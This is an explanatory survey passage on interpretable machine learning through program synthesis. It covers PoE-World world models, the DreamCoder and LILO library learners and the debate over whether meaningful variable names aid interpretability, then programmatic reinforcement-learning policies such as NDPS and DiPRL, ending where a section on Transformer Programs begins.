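A world model predicts what will happen next, for example in a video game after the player presses a button. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, built world models from many small Python programs, each of which covers one regularity. One program might make the player die on touching a skull, and another might set the player's speed to -2 when the player is on a platform and the action is "left". A language model writes them after seeing less than a minute of play. The system treats each program's prediction as a probability distribution with a peak at the predicted value, then multiplies the distributions:

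`P(next state) is proportional to P1^w1 * P2^w2 * P3^w3 ...`

Gradient descent sets the weights w, and the system deletes programs with very low weights. Suppose that the speed can be -2, 0 or 2. One program gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With equal weights, -2 and 0 each end up with a probability of 0.47. If the first program has twice the weight of the second, the probability of -2 rises to 0.88. A program that doesn't apply gives every value the same probability and so has no effect.

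Each small program is easy to read, but the full model for Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, has over 4,000 lines. Where the programs disagree, the prediction also depends on their weights. WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes a single program, described the same game in under 100 lines. Its program was much quicker to read but badly wrong, because it let the player fly and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. On test frames, the longer model correctly predicted 76% of the properties of moving objects, compared with 58% for WorldCoder, but it got the whole next frame right only 31% of the time.

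That was enough for planning. PoE-World was the only method tested that scored in Montezuma's Revenge, which it did by reaching a key. A standard neural network trained by trial and error had no points after 20 million steps. In a separate count, planning with PoE-World succeeded in five of nine tries. In Pong, PoE-World lost by about 12 points, while the same kind of network lost by 21 after 100,000 steps and won by 17 after 20 million.

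The words "player", "skull" and "ladder" came from an object detector, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair by hand for each game. The programs never processed pixels, so a person had already decided what the variables stood for. *CASSANDRA* (2026) points out another limit, that PoE-World and the similar system in *One Life to Learn* (2025) had not yet been tested in complicated random environments.

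When the rules are known, code has a clear advantage over direct prediction by a language model. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) had a language model turn written rules into programs and checked them before use. The programs made no mistakes over 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each step itself made its first mistake at step 2.3 on average. But tidier code is not necessarily more accurate. In *OPINE-World* (2026), programs written for unfamiliar games predicted less accurately when their code had to be organised by type of object.

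A readable law can also be false. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested earlier code-writing methods on a robot arm with two joints, using three language models. Every resulting program moved the fingertip as if it were floating freely, although its position depends entirely on the joint angles. Anyone who knows how an arm works could find and correct that mistake in the code.

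## DreamCoder, LILO and the argument about variable names

A name like `inexperienced_canoe_racer` tells a reader something about a program, though it may be false, and does not affect what the program computes. When a language model writes both the code and the names, it is hard to judge how much each contributes to readability. DreamCoder makes this easier to examine because it invents its own functions and leaves them unnamed. A later system, LILO, uses a language model to name functions like these.

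### A library that grows

Most program synthesis depends on a domain-specific language designed by an expert. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) wanted a system to build such a language by itself. The system starts with a few basic functions and typically 100 to 200 tasks, each specified by a handful of examples. It then repeats three phases named after waking and sleeping.

In the waking phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks, using a neural network to predict which functions a solution is likely to use, as in DeepCoder. In the first sleep phase, it looks for code that several solutions share and turns it into new library functions.

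The second sleep phase, dreaming, trains the network. The original tasks are too few for this, so half of the training examples come from random programs built from the library. The system runs each random program to get inputs and outputs, searches for the most probable program that does the same thing, and trains the network to predict that one. Training the network to predict only the most probable program also leads to tidier code. In a test with simple arithmetic, it reduced the rate of pointless additions of zero from 31.9% to 2.5%.

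The library and the network speed up the search in different ways. The number of programs to try is roughly

`breadth ^ depth`

where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of likely functions at each point. With ten likely functions, there are a million programs with six parts. Suppose two new library functions reduce the solution to three parts. There are now twelve functions to choose from, but only 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 programs. If the network narrows the choice to four functions at each point, 64 programs remain.

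### From repeated code to a function

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in a later version of *DreamCoder*, print an example that starts with two solutions. The first program doubles every number in a list, and the second subtracts 1 from every number. With plainer words in place of some of the original ones, they look like this:

```
(Y (λ (self list) (if (empty? list) nil
  (cons (+ (first list) (first list)) (self (rest list))))))

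(Y (λ (self list) (if (empty? list) nil
  (cons (- (first list) 1) (self (rest list))))))
```

The notation mixes lambda calculus, a mathematical way of writing functions, with Lisp, a programming language from the 1950s. `rest` is everything after the first element of a list. `cons` puts an element at the front of a list, and `nil` is the empty list. `Y` lets a function call itself, here under the name `self`. If the list is empty, the first program returns the empty list. Otherwise, it doubles the first number and puts it in front of the result of running the same program on the rest of the list.

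The programs differ only in the middle, where one has `(+ (first list) (first list))` and the other `(- (first list) 1)`. Software that looked only for identical pieces of code would find little more than scraps like `(self (rest list))`. DreamCoder also considers about 10^14 ways of rewriting the programs without changing what they do, which it can store compactly because they overlap so much. One of these moves the part that differs out of the loop and puts a placeholder, f, where it was. What remains is the same in both programs, and it becomes a library function:

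```
map = (λ (f) (Y (λ (self list) (if (empty? list) nil
        (cons (f (first list)) (self (rest list)))))))
```

The two solutions shrink to `(map (λ (z) (+ z z)))` and `(map (λ (z) (- z 1)))`.

DreamCoder scores a library higher when the library and the solutions written with it are shorter in total. If each function, variable and number counts as one symbol, the original programs have 27 symbols in total. The definition of `map` has 12 and the new solutions have four each, which brings the total down to 20. Each further task of this kind saves about ten more symbols. The real score uses probabilities instead of a plain count, but works in much the same way.

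The name `map` comes from human programmers, who have used the same function for decades. An early abstract by Ellis, Morales and colleagues (2018) prints the learned functions as f1, f2, f3 and so on, and the researchers added explanations in English. They describe the first function below as the maximum element in a list l, and the second as whether l contains k:

```
f2(l)   = (foldr l 0 (λ (x a) (if (> a x) a x)))
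f3(l,k) = (foldr l (is-nil l) (λ (x a) (if a a (= k x))))
```

`foldr` goes through a list and uses each element x to update a running result a, which starts at the value given after the list. In f2, the result starts at 0 and changes only when a larger number appears, so for the list -3, -5 the function returns 0, which isn't in the list. In f3, the result starts as the answer to "is the list empty?", probably because the basic language had no simpler way to write "false". For an empty list that answer is "true", so f3 returns "true" whatever number it is checking for. Both explanations are reasonable summaries, but anyone who read only the summaries would miss these exceptions.

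New functions can also use earlier ones. While learning to process lists, the system first invented a function that filters a list, then used it to find the maximum, then used that to find the nth largest element, and finally sorted lists by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls. Written with only the basic functions, it has 32 calls, and the researchers estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years. With the library, the search took less than ten minutes. The short version is easy to read for someone who knows that one of the functions means "nth largest". Because that function has no name, other readers have to work out its meaning from a definition that uses several other unnamed functions.

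### What DreamCoder achieved

On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. With the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best entry's 82.4%. The competition supplied a separate handmade library for each problem, while DreamCoder used a single library it had learned. It also solved nearly all the test tasks in drawing pictures and building towers of blocks. Versions without the library or without the network never got above 60%.

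The system also learned formulas from physics. Given numerical examples of 60 laws and identities, it invented operations on vectors and used them to find 93.3% of the formulas in its best run and 84.3% on average. In the most ambitious experiment, it began with little more than the basic functions of early Lisp and solved all 20 of the beginners' programming exercises it was given. This took about a year of processor time, spread over 64 processors.

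Ellis and colleagues called such layered libraries naturally interpretable, but they did not test this on readers. In the 2021 version, they concede that some drawing functions, which they labelled "arc" and "s-curve", may be less interpretable even though the system found them useful. Short code also may not match the concepts people would choose. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which this kind of library learning partly explained which pieces people reuse, but only with extra assumptions, such as that people also try to save effort in their movements.

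### Adding the names

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LILO* that reading a DreamCoder library takes both expertise in the subject and knowledge of lambda calculus. LILO keeps DreamCoder's cycle of searching and compressing, but first has a language model, OpenAI's Codex, try to write solutions from short descriptions of the tasks. A faster compression tool, Stitch, then extracts up to ten functions. Finally, another language model, GPT-3.5, writes a name and description for each function from its code and some examples of its use.

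One of these functions started out as `fn_42`:

`(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))`

GPT-3.5 named the function `vowel_regex`, where "regex" is short for regular expression, a pattern for matching text. Later functions could use that name, so a consonant was written as `(not vowel_regex)`. A function that replaces a consonant at the start of a word was named `replace_consonant_with_substring`.

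Grand and colleagues tested several versions of the system on editing words, answering questions about scenes of simple objects, and drawing. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each version solved, averaged over three runs.

| | Editing words | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
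| Language model, unnamed library | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, named library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO: language model, search and named library | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Giving the language model an unnamed library lowered its average score on editing words by 22.9 points. Grand and colleagues report a drop of 30.6 points, but that is the difference between the best runs. They compared the effect to code obfuscation, in which someone deliberately makes a program hard to read. Adding names recovered 9.7 points of the loss. On scenes, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and on drawing, the names made no difference. Without the extra search, then, the language model did no better with a named library than with none.

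The full system had the highest averages. But compared with using the language model and search without a library, it gained only about half a point on the first two kinds of task. It gained 11 points on drawing, where its results varied widely from run to run. These results are good evidence that names affected the performance of Codex, which was trained on code that people wrote and named, but weaker evidence that learned libraries help a language model solve tasks.

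Later work gives further reason for caution. *ReaComp* (2026) cites a re-evaluation of another library-learning system, TroVE, which suggested that some reported gains may shrink when every method gets the same computing power. *VeriBase* (2026) mentions a similar study of mathematical proofs, which found that systems seldom reused the lemmas in their libraries and did not measurably improve.

In another experiment, Grand and colleagues froze each finished library and ran a search that received no descriptions in English. Function names could have no direct effect on this search because it uses only what the functions do. It would have found the same programs if `vowel_regex` had still been called `fn_42`. With LILO's library, the search solved 64.3% of the word-editing tasks, 92.6% of the scene questions and 41.1% of the drawings. With only the basic functions, it solved 22.0%, 29.1% and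 0.9%.

### Names that mislead

Some of GPT-3.5's names and descriptions were wrong. Grand and colleagues point out that it named two polygon-drawing functions for moving and rotating in a loop, without mentioning polygons. It also described a length as doubling when the length stays constant. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions one after another, so it sometimes carried a correct idea about one function over to another where it was false.

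In the library for editing words, six of the ten descriptions wrongly mention pieces of text "separated by periods". The words came from an English dictionary and contain no periods. In a regular expression, a period stands for any character, and the code uses it to split a word into its letters. The function `replace_substring_if_match` also has a misleading name, because it doesn't replace anything. One program that uses it adds an "i" after every vowel, but a reader who trusted the name would expect the "i" to replace the vowel.

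Today's language models would probably make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5, but good documentation can't fix a library based on a false assumption. In *From Abstraction to Action* (2026), language models designed and documented libraries for carrying out instructions on a game board. Two of the libraries covered about the same ideas, but one wrongly treated the board as a rectangular grid. Performance was worse with that library than with no library.

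### Sprinklers, rain and random strings

Researchers worried about suggestive names long before machines could write them. In a 1976 passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He thought they should call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. *Truly Part of You* recounts another of his examples, in which a program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. Renaming "state of mind" to "G1073" makes the program seem to contain much less knowledge about happiness.

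John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, turned this into an argument about interpretability. His example is a small probabilistic model. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The model looks very easy to understand. But the mathematics doesn't depend on the words, so one could replace them with random strings:

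```
season -> sprinkler, rain        x71 -> q20, k94
sprinkler, rain -> wet           q20, k94 -> m38
wet -> slippery                  m38 -> t15
```

Suppose that in spring it rains on 30% of days, the sprinkler independently runs on 20%, and either one always wets the sidewalk. The sidewalk is then wet with probability 1 - 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, and if it is wet, it has rained with probability 0.3 / 0.44, or about 0.68. The calculation is the same if the variables are called k94 and m38. Wentworth adds that the same model could describe sleep. The season affects bedroom temperature and how much someone exercises, both affect how well they sleep, and their sleep affects how much work they get done the next day. Without the names, a reader can't tell from the diagram which of the two it describes.

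Wentworth thinks interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world. If researchers find a neuron that reliably responds to trees, they have interpreted that neuron. The equivalent for a probabilistic model would be to remove the label "tree" from a variable and work out what the variable represents from the rest of the model. Wentworth thinks this is just as hard as interpreting a neuron, and that people are no better at checking whether the label was right. He even suggests it could be called lucky that deep learning is ahead, because an unlabelled neuron at least doesn't give anyone the false impression that they understand it.

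### What a reader can recover without names

Several people who replied to the post thought this went too far. One, a researcher in probabilistic programming, distinguished interpretable names from interpretable structure, and argued that the structure stays interpretable when the names are poor because the designers of such systems usually choose meaningful building blocks. The researcher's examples were Bayesian Program Learning, which describes characters as pen strokes, and the time-series language of Saad and colleagues.

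The airline program in that language is a fair test. With random names it might be written `(a + b) * (c + d + d) + a`, and a reader would learn very little from that. But the language has only five building blocks, all with short definitions. A reader who plotted c would see a repeating pattern and, since c can't represent anything else, could safely restore its original name.

Functions that a system invents can pass this test too. Most people who see the definition of `fn_42` will recognise the vowels. But if random symbols replace the letters as well, the definition shows only one of the 65,780 possible sets of five symbols out of 26. A reader would have to study how the symbols occur in words to work out that these are the vowels. Given enough time, a reader can recover a function's name from its definition, but someone has to explain the inputs and basic functions it is built from.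 A neural network's inputs can have labels too, but its hidden units seldom have definitions short enough to read.

Wentworth's example is effective because "sprinkler" and "rain" are inputs of this kind, which the diagram doesn't define. Another reply pointed out that in practice the season might come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Anyone could check these connections, whatever the variables were called. This is a good answer for models that people wire up by hand. The counter-argument is that handmade models can't do what deep learning does, so the fair comparison is with models that invent their own variables from raw data. Nobody has connected those variables to anything. Evans and Grefenstette's system is a small example of how this can go wrong, since its rules were readable but it assigned the symbol 9 to images of 0.

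Another reply to Wentworth's post was about the number of parts. Suppose a probabilistic program solves a problem with M unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is clearly easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, nobody will understand either. DreamCoder's libraries are small, with about 20 functions for lists and 11 for the programming exercises. LILO's library for editing words was also small, with ten functions, but six of their descriptions contained the same mistake. A person could correct those six in an afternoon, but people could check only a small sample of a library with a million functions.

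Others argued that structure limits what a system can compute, which leaves fewer places where something dangerous could happen. Some of these limits don't depend on names. Whatever one calls `map`, it visits each element once and returns a list of the same length, provided that f gives one result for each element. In the sprinkler model, once m38 is known, x71 gives no further information about t15. One can also recognise a standard calculation in unlabelled code and replace it with a well-tested version, without knowing what the data represent. One objection was that a neural network is also a circuit, and its connections also limit which parts can influence one another. That is true, but a typical network's limits are much looser. One couldn't tell from its wiring alone that it returns one number for each number it receives, without mixing them.

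One commenter listed large programs that are both useful and far more legible than neural networks: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. No one understands the whole of any of these programs, but people can find the part they need and change it, so size alone doesn't make a program opaque. These programs are weaker evidence about machine learning, because people wrote them and chose their structure and names. The commenter acknowledged that program synthesis was still a long way from producing anything similar. Wentworth extended his argument to ordinary software, where many bugs come from a variable that no longer represents what its name suggests.

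### A program for the whole world

The pessimists were mostly thinking of much larger models. One imagined a learned program containing everything from the usual colour of tyres to the sort of mathematics problem in which a particular inequality might help. It could have billions of parts that no person had chosen. This pessimist thought the program would be illegible, and that a neural network with the same knowledge would be even worse. A related worry was that nobody knows how to name a great physicist's hunches in English, whether they are stored as code or as weights.

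Nobody has built such a program, so this is speculation, but existing systems give some idea of the scale. PoE-World needed over 4,000 lines for a single Atari game, and its objects came with names. One commenter proposed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Another replied that the handwriting model is a counterexample, and suggested that such models are too simple only for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task. The narrower claim is more plausible, and it means that the argument about the whole world is no reason to avoid readable programs for limited tasks such as editing text or forecasting passenger numbers.

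The argument about names applies most directly to grounding, one of the four meanings of "interpretable". If nobody has connected a program's variables to the world, the program is no better grounded than a network, and it may be worse because a plausible name discourages people from checking. The argument applies less to whether a reader can follow each part, since a good definition can make up for a missing name. In principle, it doesn't affect Lipton's strict test of simulatability, because a patient reader can still calculate 0.68 from k94 and m38. Random names probably make this slower and mistakes more likely, but experiments with readers would have to test that.

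Automatic checking doesn't depend on names either. Software could prove that q20 is never on when k94 is on. Whether this means the sprinkler stays off in the rain depends on what q20 and k94 are connected to.

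## Game-playing and control policies written as programs

A program that drives a car is easier to connect to the world than a diagram of sprinklers, because its inputs come from known sensors and its outputs control the steering and the accelerator. Such a program is a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, a system learns its policy by trial and error, using a reward that measures how well it is doing. The policy is usually a neural network, but it can also be written as source code, which makes it a programmatic policy.

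Programmatic policies have three commonly claimed advantages: people can read them, software can prove properties of them, and they keep working in situations that did not come up in training. Papers often claim all three at once, but a policy can have any one without the others. The claim about new situations is the most disputed.

### A program that imitates a network

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) worked with TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Many times a second, the policy reads 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering.

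Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) first trains a neural network to drive, then looks for a program that imitates it. The search can compare the program with the network at every moment. It works badly to search by reward alone, changing a program slightly, letting it drive a lap and keeping the change if the reward goes up. Swapping one sensor for another can make a program that drives reasonably well hit the wall, so the reward can differ sharply between similar programs. The reward also sums up a whole lap, so a low reward doesn't show which decision was wrong.

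A person supplies a sketch, here a grammar that limits the programs the search may try. The grammar allows if-statements that test weighted sums of sensor readings, with a PID controller in each branch. Engineers use a PID controller to keep a quantity near a target by adding three terms: one for the current error, one for the sum of recent errors and one for how fast the reading is changing. The search must find the conditions, the sensors and all the numbers.

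First, the network drives a lap while the software records the sensor readings and the network's actions. The search then lists programs with a similar structure to the current one, starting with the shortest. It fits their numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which values to try next, and keeps the program with the smallest distance from the network:

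`distance = sum over recorded moments of |program's action - network's action|`

An imperfect imitator soon reaches places where the network never went, such as right beside a wall, so the recordings have no examples of what to do there. The new program therefore drives a lap too, and the software adds its sensor readings to the recordings, along with what the network would have done at each moment. The search repeats these steps until the program's reward stops improving.

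Without either the added readings or the sketch, the search found no program within twelve hours that could finish the race. Without a network to imitate, it succeeded only on the easier of two tracks, and the program it found took twice as long per lap as the one found with a network.

### One controller, line by line

This is the acceleration program that NDPS found on the harder track, Aalborg. The original repeats the whole formula in both branches, but only the target differs, so this version gives the formula once:

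```
if -0.001 < track_pos < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
accelerate = 3.97 * (target - rpm)
           + 0.01 * (sum of target - rpm over the last 5 readings)
           + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

`track_pos` ranges from -1 to 1 and is 0 on the centre line, and `rpm` is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The first four lines of code aim for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. If the engine speed is steady at 0.42 and the car is on the centre line, the next line of code gives 3.97 × 0.02, or about 0.08, so the car speeds up a little. Anywhere else it gives -0.08 and the car slows down. The sum of recent errors adds or subtracts at most 0.03, so it hardly matters. The last line of code resists sudden changes. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, it contributes -0.49, which outweighs everything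 else.

The steering program is a single PID formula that pulls `track_pos` back towards 0. Together, the two programs use only two of the 29 sensors, so a reader can tell that the car has no information about the road ahead and reacts to a bend only once it has started to leave the centre line. The only reason a reader can give for the target being 0.44 rather than 0.45 is that 0.44 fitted the network's driving.

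The program is also a poor description of the network it replaces, because its steering varied only about a quarter as much as the network's. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) lists NDPS among the surrogate models, which are readable policies trained to imitate an opaque one. Only eight of the survey's 88 works on interpretable policies used programs, while 27 used decision trees.

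### Lap times and proofs

The program was slower than the network, taking 62 seconds per lap on the easier track to the network's 54, and 2 minutes 39 seconds on Aalborg to the network's 1 minute 50. But it coped much better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors the program relies on failed half the time, it drove 1,976 metres on one track and 1,477 on the other before crashing, while the network drove 21 and 71. On four tracks not used in training, the program finished every race and the network crashed every time.

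Verma and colleagues also used standard verification software to prove two properties. One is that acceleration is smooth. If the changes in engine speed over the last six readings add up to less than 0.006, two successive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. The program is simple enough that a reader can check this by hand. Switching between the two targets changes the command by about 0.16, and the changes in engine speed can add at most about 0.32, for a total of about 0.48.

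The other property is that the acceleration command always stays between -54.53 and 53.03 when the sensor readings are in their normal ranges. The researchers concede that this bound is not very useful, because the simulator cuts off extreme commands anyway. Neither property guarantees that the car stays on the track. Proving that would also require a mathematical model of the car and the road.

The researchers' network had three layers of 600 units, and in 2018 they knew of no tool that could verify a network that large in a reasonable time. But verification doesn't always require source code. In 2017, Cai and colleagues proved small recursive networks correct.

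### Training a soft program

NDPS needs a good network to imitate. The alternative is to relax the program itself and train it directly on the reward. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) found in *DiPRL* that π-PRL, an earlier method of this kind, often lost much of its performance when the relaxed program was discretised.

Both methods learn programs of the form "if this, do A; otherwise, if that, do B; otherwise do C". Each condition tests whether a weighted sum of the inputs is above zero. During training, the system runs a mixture of shorter and longer programs, and each if-statement partly follows both branches. π-PRL trains this mixture, keeps the most probable program and tunes it further. If several programs in the mixture were useful, keeping only one loses most of what they contributed.

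DiPRL makes the mixture settle on one program during training by penalising its entropy, a measure of how spread out the weights are:

`H = - sum over program lengths d of p(d) * log p(d)`

Here p(d) is the weight on the program of length d. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, H is 1.03 and discretisation discards half of the mixture. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, H is 0.11 and discretisation discards only 2%. The discarded share never exceeds H. The penalty starts very weak, because a system that commits too early may miss better programs, and it grows as long as H is above a small target. When the target was set to zero, the average score on DoorKey, a task about fetching a key and opening a door, fell from 0.95 to 0.61.

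The table shows average rewards over three runs, and higher is better. The neural policies were trained with PPO, a standard method.

| Task | Neural network | π-PRL, mixture | π-PRL, discretised | π-PRL, tuned again | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | -98.6 | -172.5 | -178.6 | -171.8 | -110.8 |
| Pushing a puck with a robot arm | -87.1 | -82.4 | -102.7 | -80.4 | -78.6 |
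| Two-legged robot jumping hurdles | -780 | 250 | -849 | -444 | 724 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | -657 | 363 | -506 | -224 | 220 |

DiPRL did slightly worse than the network on DoorKey, the hill and the spacecraft landing, where it scored 260 to the network's 283. It did better on the robot tasks, but plain PPO is known to struggle with these, so the results don't rule out a network doing as well. The results on the hurdles also show a gap in the theory. π-PRL's entropy was already down to 0.004 there, yet its reward collapsed at discretisation. The limit on the discarded share covers only the choice of program, while discretisation also turns soft if-statements into hard ones.

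For CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, DiPRL found a program that gets the maximum score:

`if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*speed - 6.6*angle - 2.3*turning_speed > 0: left, else: right`

If the pole leans to the right, the sum is negative and the cart moves right, back under the pole. This program is an artificial neuron, like the one for the three-input rule. Whether it is called a program or a network, it is readable because it is small and its inputs have names.

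The language has no loops or memory. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that on tasks that need them, DiPRL may produce a readable program that performs poorly. They have not tested whether people understand the programs.

### Factory schedules and game tactics

The same three researchers also applied programmatic policies to factories, where each job has to pass through several machines and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. In *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026), the program doesn't schedule jobs directly but chooses which of five traditional rules of thumb to apply next. The search needs no network to imitate. It makes random changes to the structure of a program and fits the numbers with Bayesian optimisation. This is one result:

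```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    pick the job with the most work left
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    pick the job with the fewest operations left
else:
    pick the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure the unevenness of machine loads, remaining job times and remaining operation times. If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program picks the job with the most work left. If ST rises to 0.9, the first sum drops to -0.50 and the second is 0.60, so the program picks the job with the fewest operations left. A reader can work this out with a calculator, but it is hard to estimate a sum of five weighted terms at a glance.

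The names don't help much either. LD stands for "machine load balance" but rises as the loads become less balanced. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-4.1 to explain the program, it wrote that the first rule applies when "resources are balanced". If the resources are the machines, that is backwards, because LD has a positive weight in the first condition.

On 16 sets of standard problems, the programs' schedules took 1% to 16% longer than the best known ones. Schedules from a neural network choosing among the same five rules took 7% to 25% longer than the best known. However, a neural system that samples complete schedules did better than the programs on 12 of the 16 sets, and a conventional solver with an hour per problem did better on all but the set with the largest problems. Hu and colleagues trained a new program for each problem, so their results don't show whether a program would work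 on problems it wasn't trained on. Their section on "policy verification" contains a plot of the program's decisions but no proof.

Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, want to learn strategies that could help people play better. They write chess tactics as logical rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. Put into plainer words, their own version of a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once, looks like this:

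```
moving a piece from square A to square B is a fork if:
    after the move, the piece on B attacks one square
    and it also attacks another square
    and those two squares are not the same
```

The original uses names such as `make_move` and `attacks`, so a chess player could probably follow it without knowing Prolog. The rules that the system learned from 1,297 moves by beginners imitated beginners better than random moves did, but random play is a weak baseline. The researchers have not yet measured whether the rules help anyone play.

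In another experiment, a transformer wrote programs for Karel, a toy robot that moves around a grid. The transformer tried at most 63 programs per task, while an earlier system, LEAPS, tried between 295 and 30,278. The transformer's programs were at least as good as those from LEAPS on five of six tasks.

Language models can also write the sketch. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), a coding agent proposes the outline of a policy and an exhaustive search fills in the gaps. On 14 games, this combination did better than either method alone, and the search by itself, running on a laptop, beat the agent alone.

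In *AutoHarness* (2026), a language model wrote complete Python policies for 16 text games. The policies did better than GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning on three games, worse on five and equally well on eight. They cost almost nothing to run, whereas the tests with GPT-5.2 cost about $640. *Code to Control* (2026), which covers Atari games and robot control, notes that revising a policy can make it worse.

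### Do programs generalise better?

The four unfamiliar racetracks seemed to show that programs generalise better than networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected a simpler explanation, that the program survived because it drove slowly. They trained new networks with a more cautious version of the reward:

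`reward = b * speed * cos(angle) - speed * |sin(angle)| - speed * |distance from centre|`

The angle is between the car's heading and the direction of the track. In the original reward, b is 1, so even in the middle of the track, going faster increases the reward only until the angle reaches 45 degrees. When b is 0.5, that limit is about 27 degrees.

The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. For the cautious networks, the brackets show how many of those that had learned the training track could also finish the new one.

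| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:41 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:52 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:17 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The cautious networks trained on Aalborg were faster than the program and still finished both new tracks. But only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that NDPS programs would crash on new tracks too if the search were good enough at finding fast programs.

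With Karel, the difference came from what the policy could observe. LEAPS programs can check only the robot's immediate surroundings, for example whether the way ahead is clear. In the original comparison, a network that received the whole grid as input solved small mazes perfectly but failed completely on 100-by-100 grids. Another network with the same narrow view as the programs also did badly, but it was an LSTM, which is harder to train. Rajabpour and colleagues used a small, simple network with the narrow view and added the robot's last action as an input, because the view alone may not show whether the robot is going up or down a staircase. This network got perfect scores on both small and large grids in four of five tasks, compared with two for the LEAPS programs. On the fifth task, collecting markers, both scored close to zero on the large grid.

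The programs generalised well largely because designers limited what they could observe, and because the search didn't find programs that drove faster. Designers can build similar limits into a network, but this doesn't make the network easier to read or verify. Rajabpour and colleagues still consider the programs more interpretable.

The third test, in which a car had to leave a parking space tighter than any in training, had no clear winner. Two of the 30 programs succeeded from all 100 starting positions, and none of the 15 networks did. Yet the networks succeeded slightly more often on average, in 18% of attempts compared with 16%. The networks' success rate had fallen from 86% in training, and the programs' from only 26%.

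Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to win on tasks that need a data structure such as a stack or a queue, which networks have trouble learning to use. Their example is a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall is not enough. A network with a memory reached the goal in about 10% of attempts. A language model that repeatedly rewrote a Python program produced breadth-first search, a textbook method that explores the nearest cells first and keeps the rest in a queue. This program solved every maze tested, including those on 100-by-100 grids. The code is easy to inspect and contains a small, harmless mistake. The line that should mark the starting cell as visited stores its row and column as two separate numbers, so the program examines that cell twice.

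This comparison was not fair. The researchers describe a robot that can sense only the cells around it, but the winning program reads the position of every wall and of the goal. Such differences can be deliberate, as in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where policies written by a language model get the full state of the game and a ready-made pathfinding function. In the Karel comparison, the language model had also surely seen breadth-first search in its training data, while the network had to learn everything from rewards. Even so, the expectation may be right. The Karel network that saw the whole grid solved small mazes but none of the large ones, whereas breadth-first search works on a map of any size.

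## Transformer Programs

A Transformer Program is both a neural network and source code, whereas the racing program imitated a network and then replaced it. Gradient descent trains a Transformer Program like any other transformer, but its design restricts the weights so strictly that software can convert the trained network into Python code that gives the same answers. This removes most doubts about whether the code represents the network faithfully. It is still unclear whether training will find a correct program, and whether people can follow the code, which often runs to hundreds of lines.

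### A programming language for transformers

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters, and stores a list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Its layers change these lists in two ways. An attention head moves information between positions by giving each position a weighted average of values from the positions that match it best. A feed-forward layer recalculates the numbers at each position separately.

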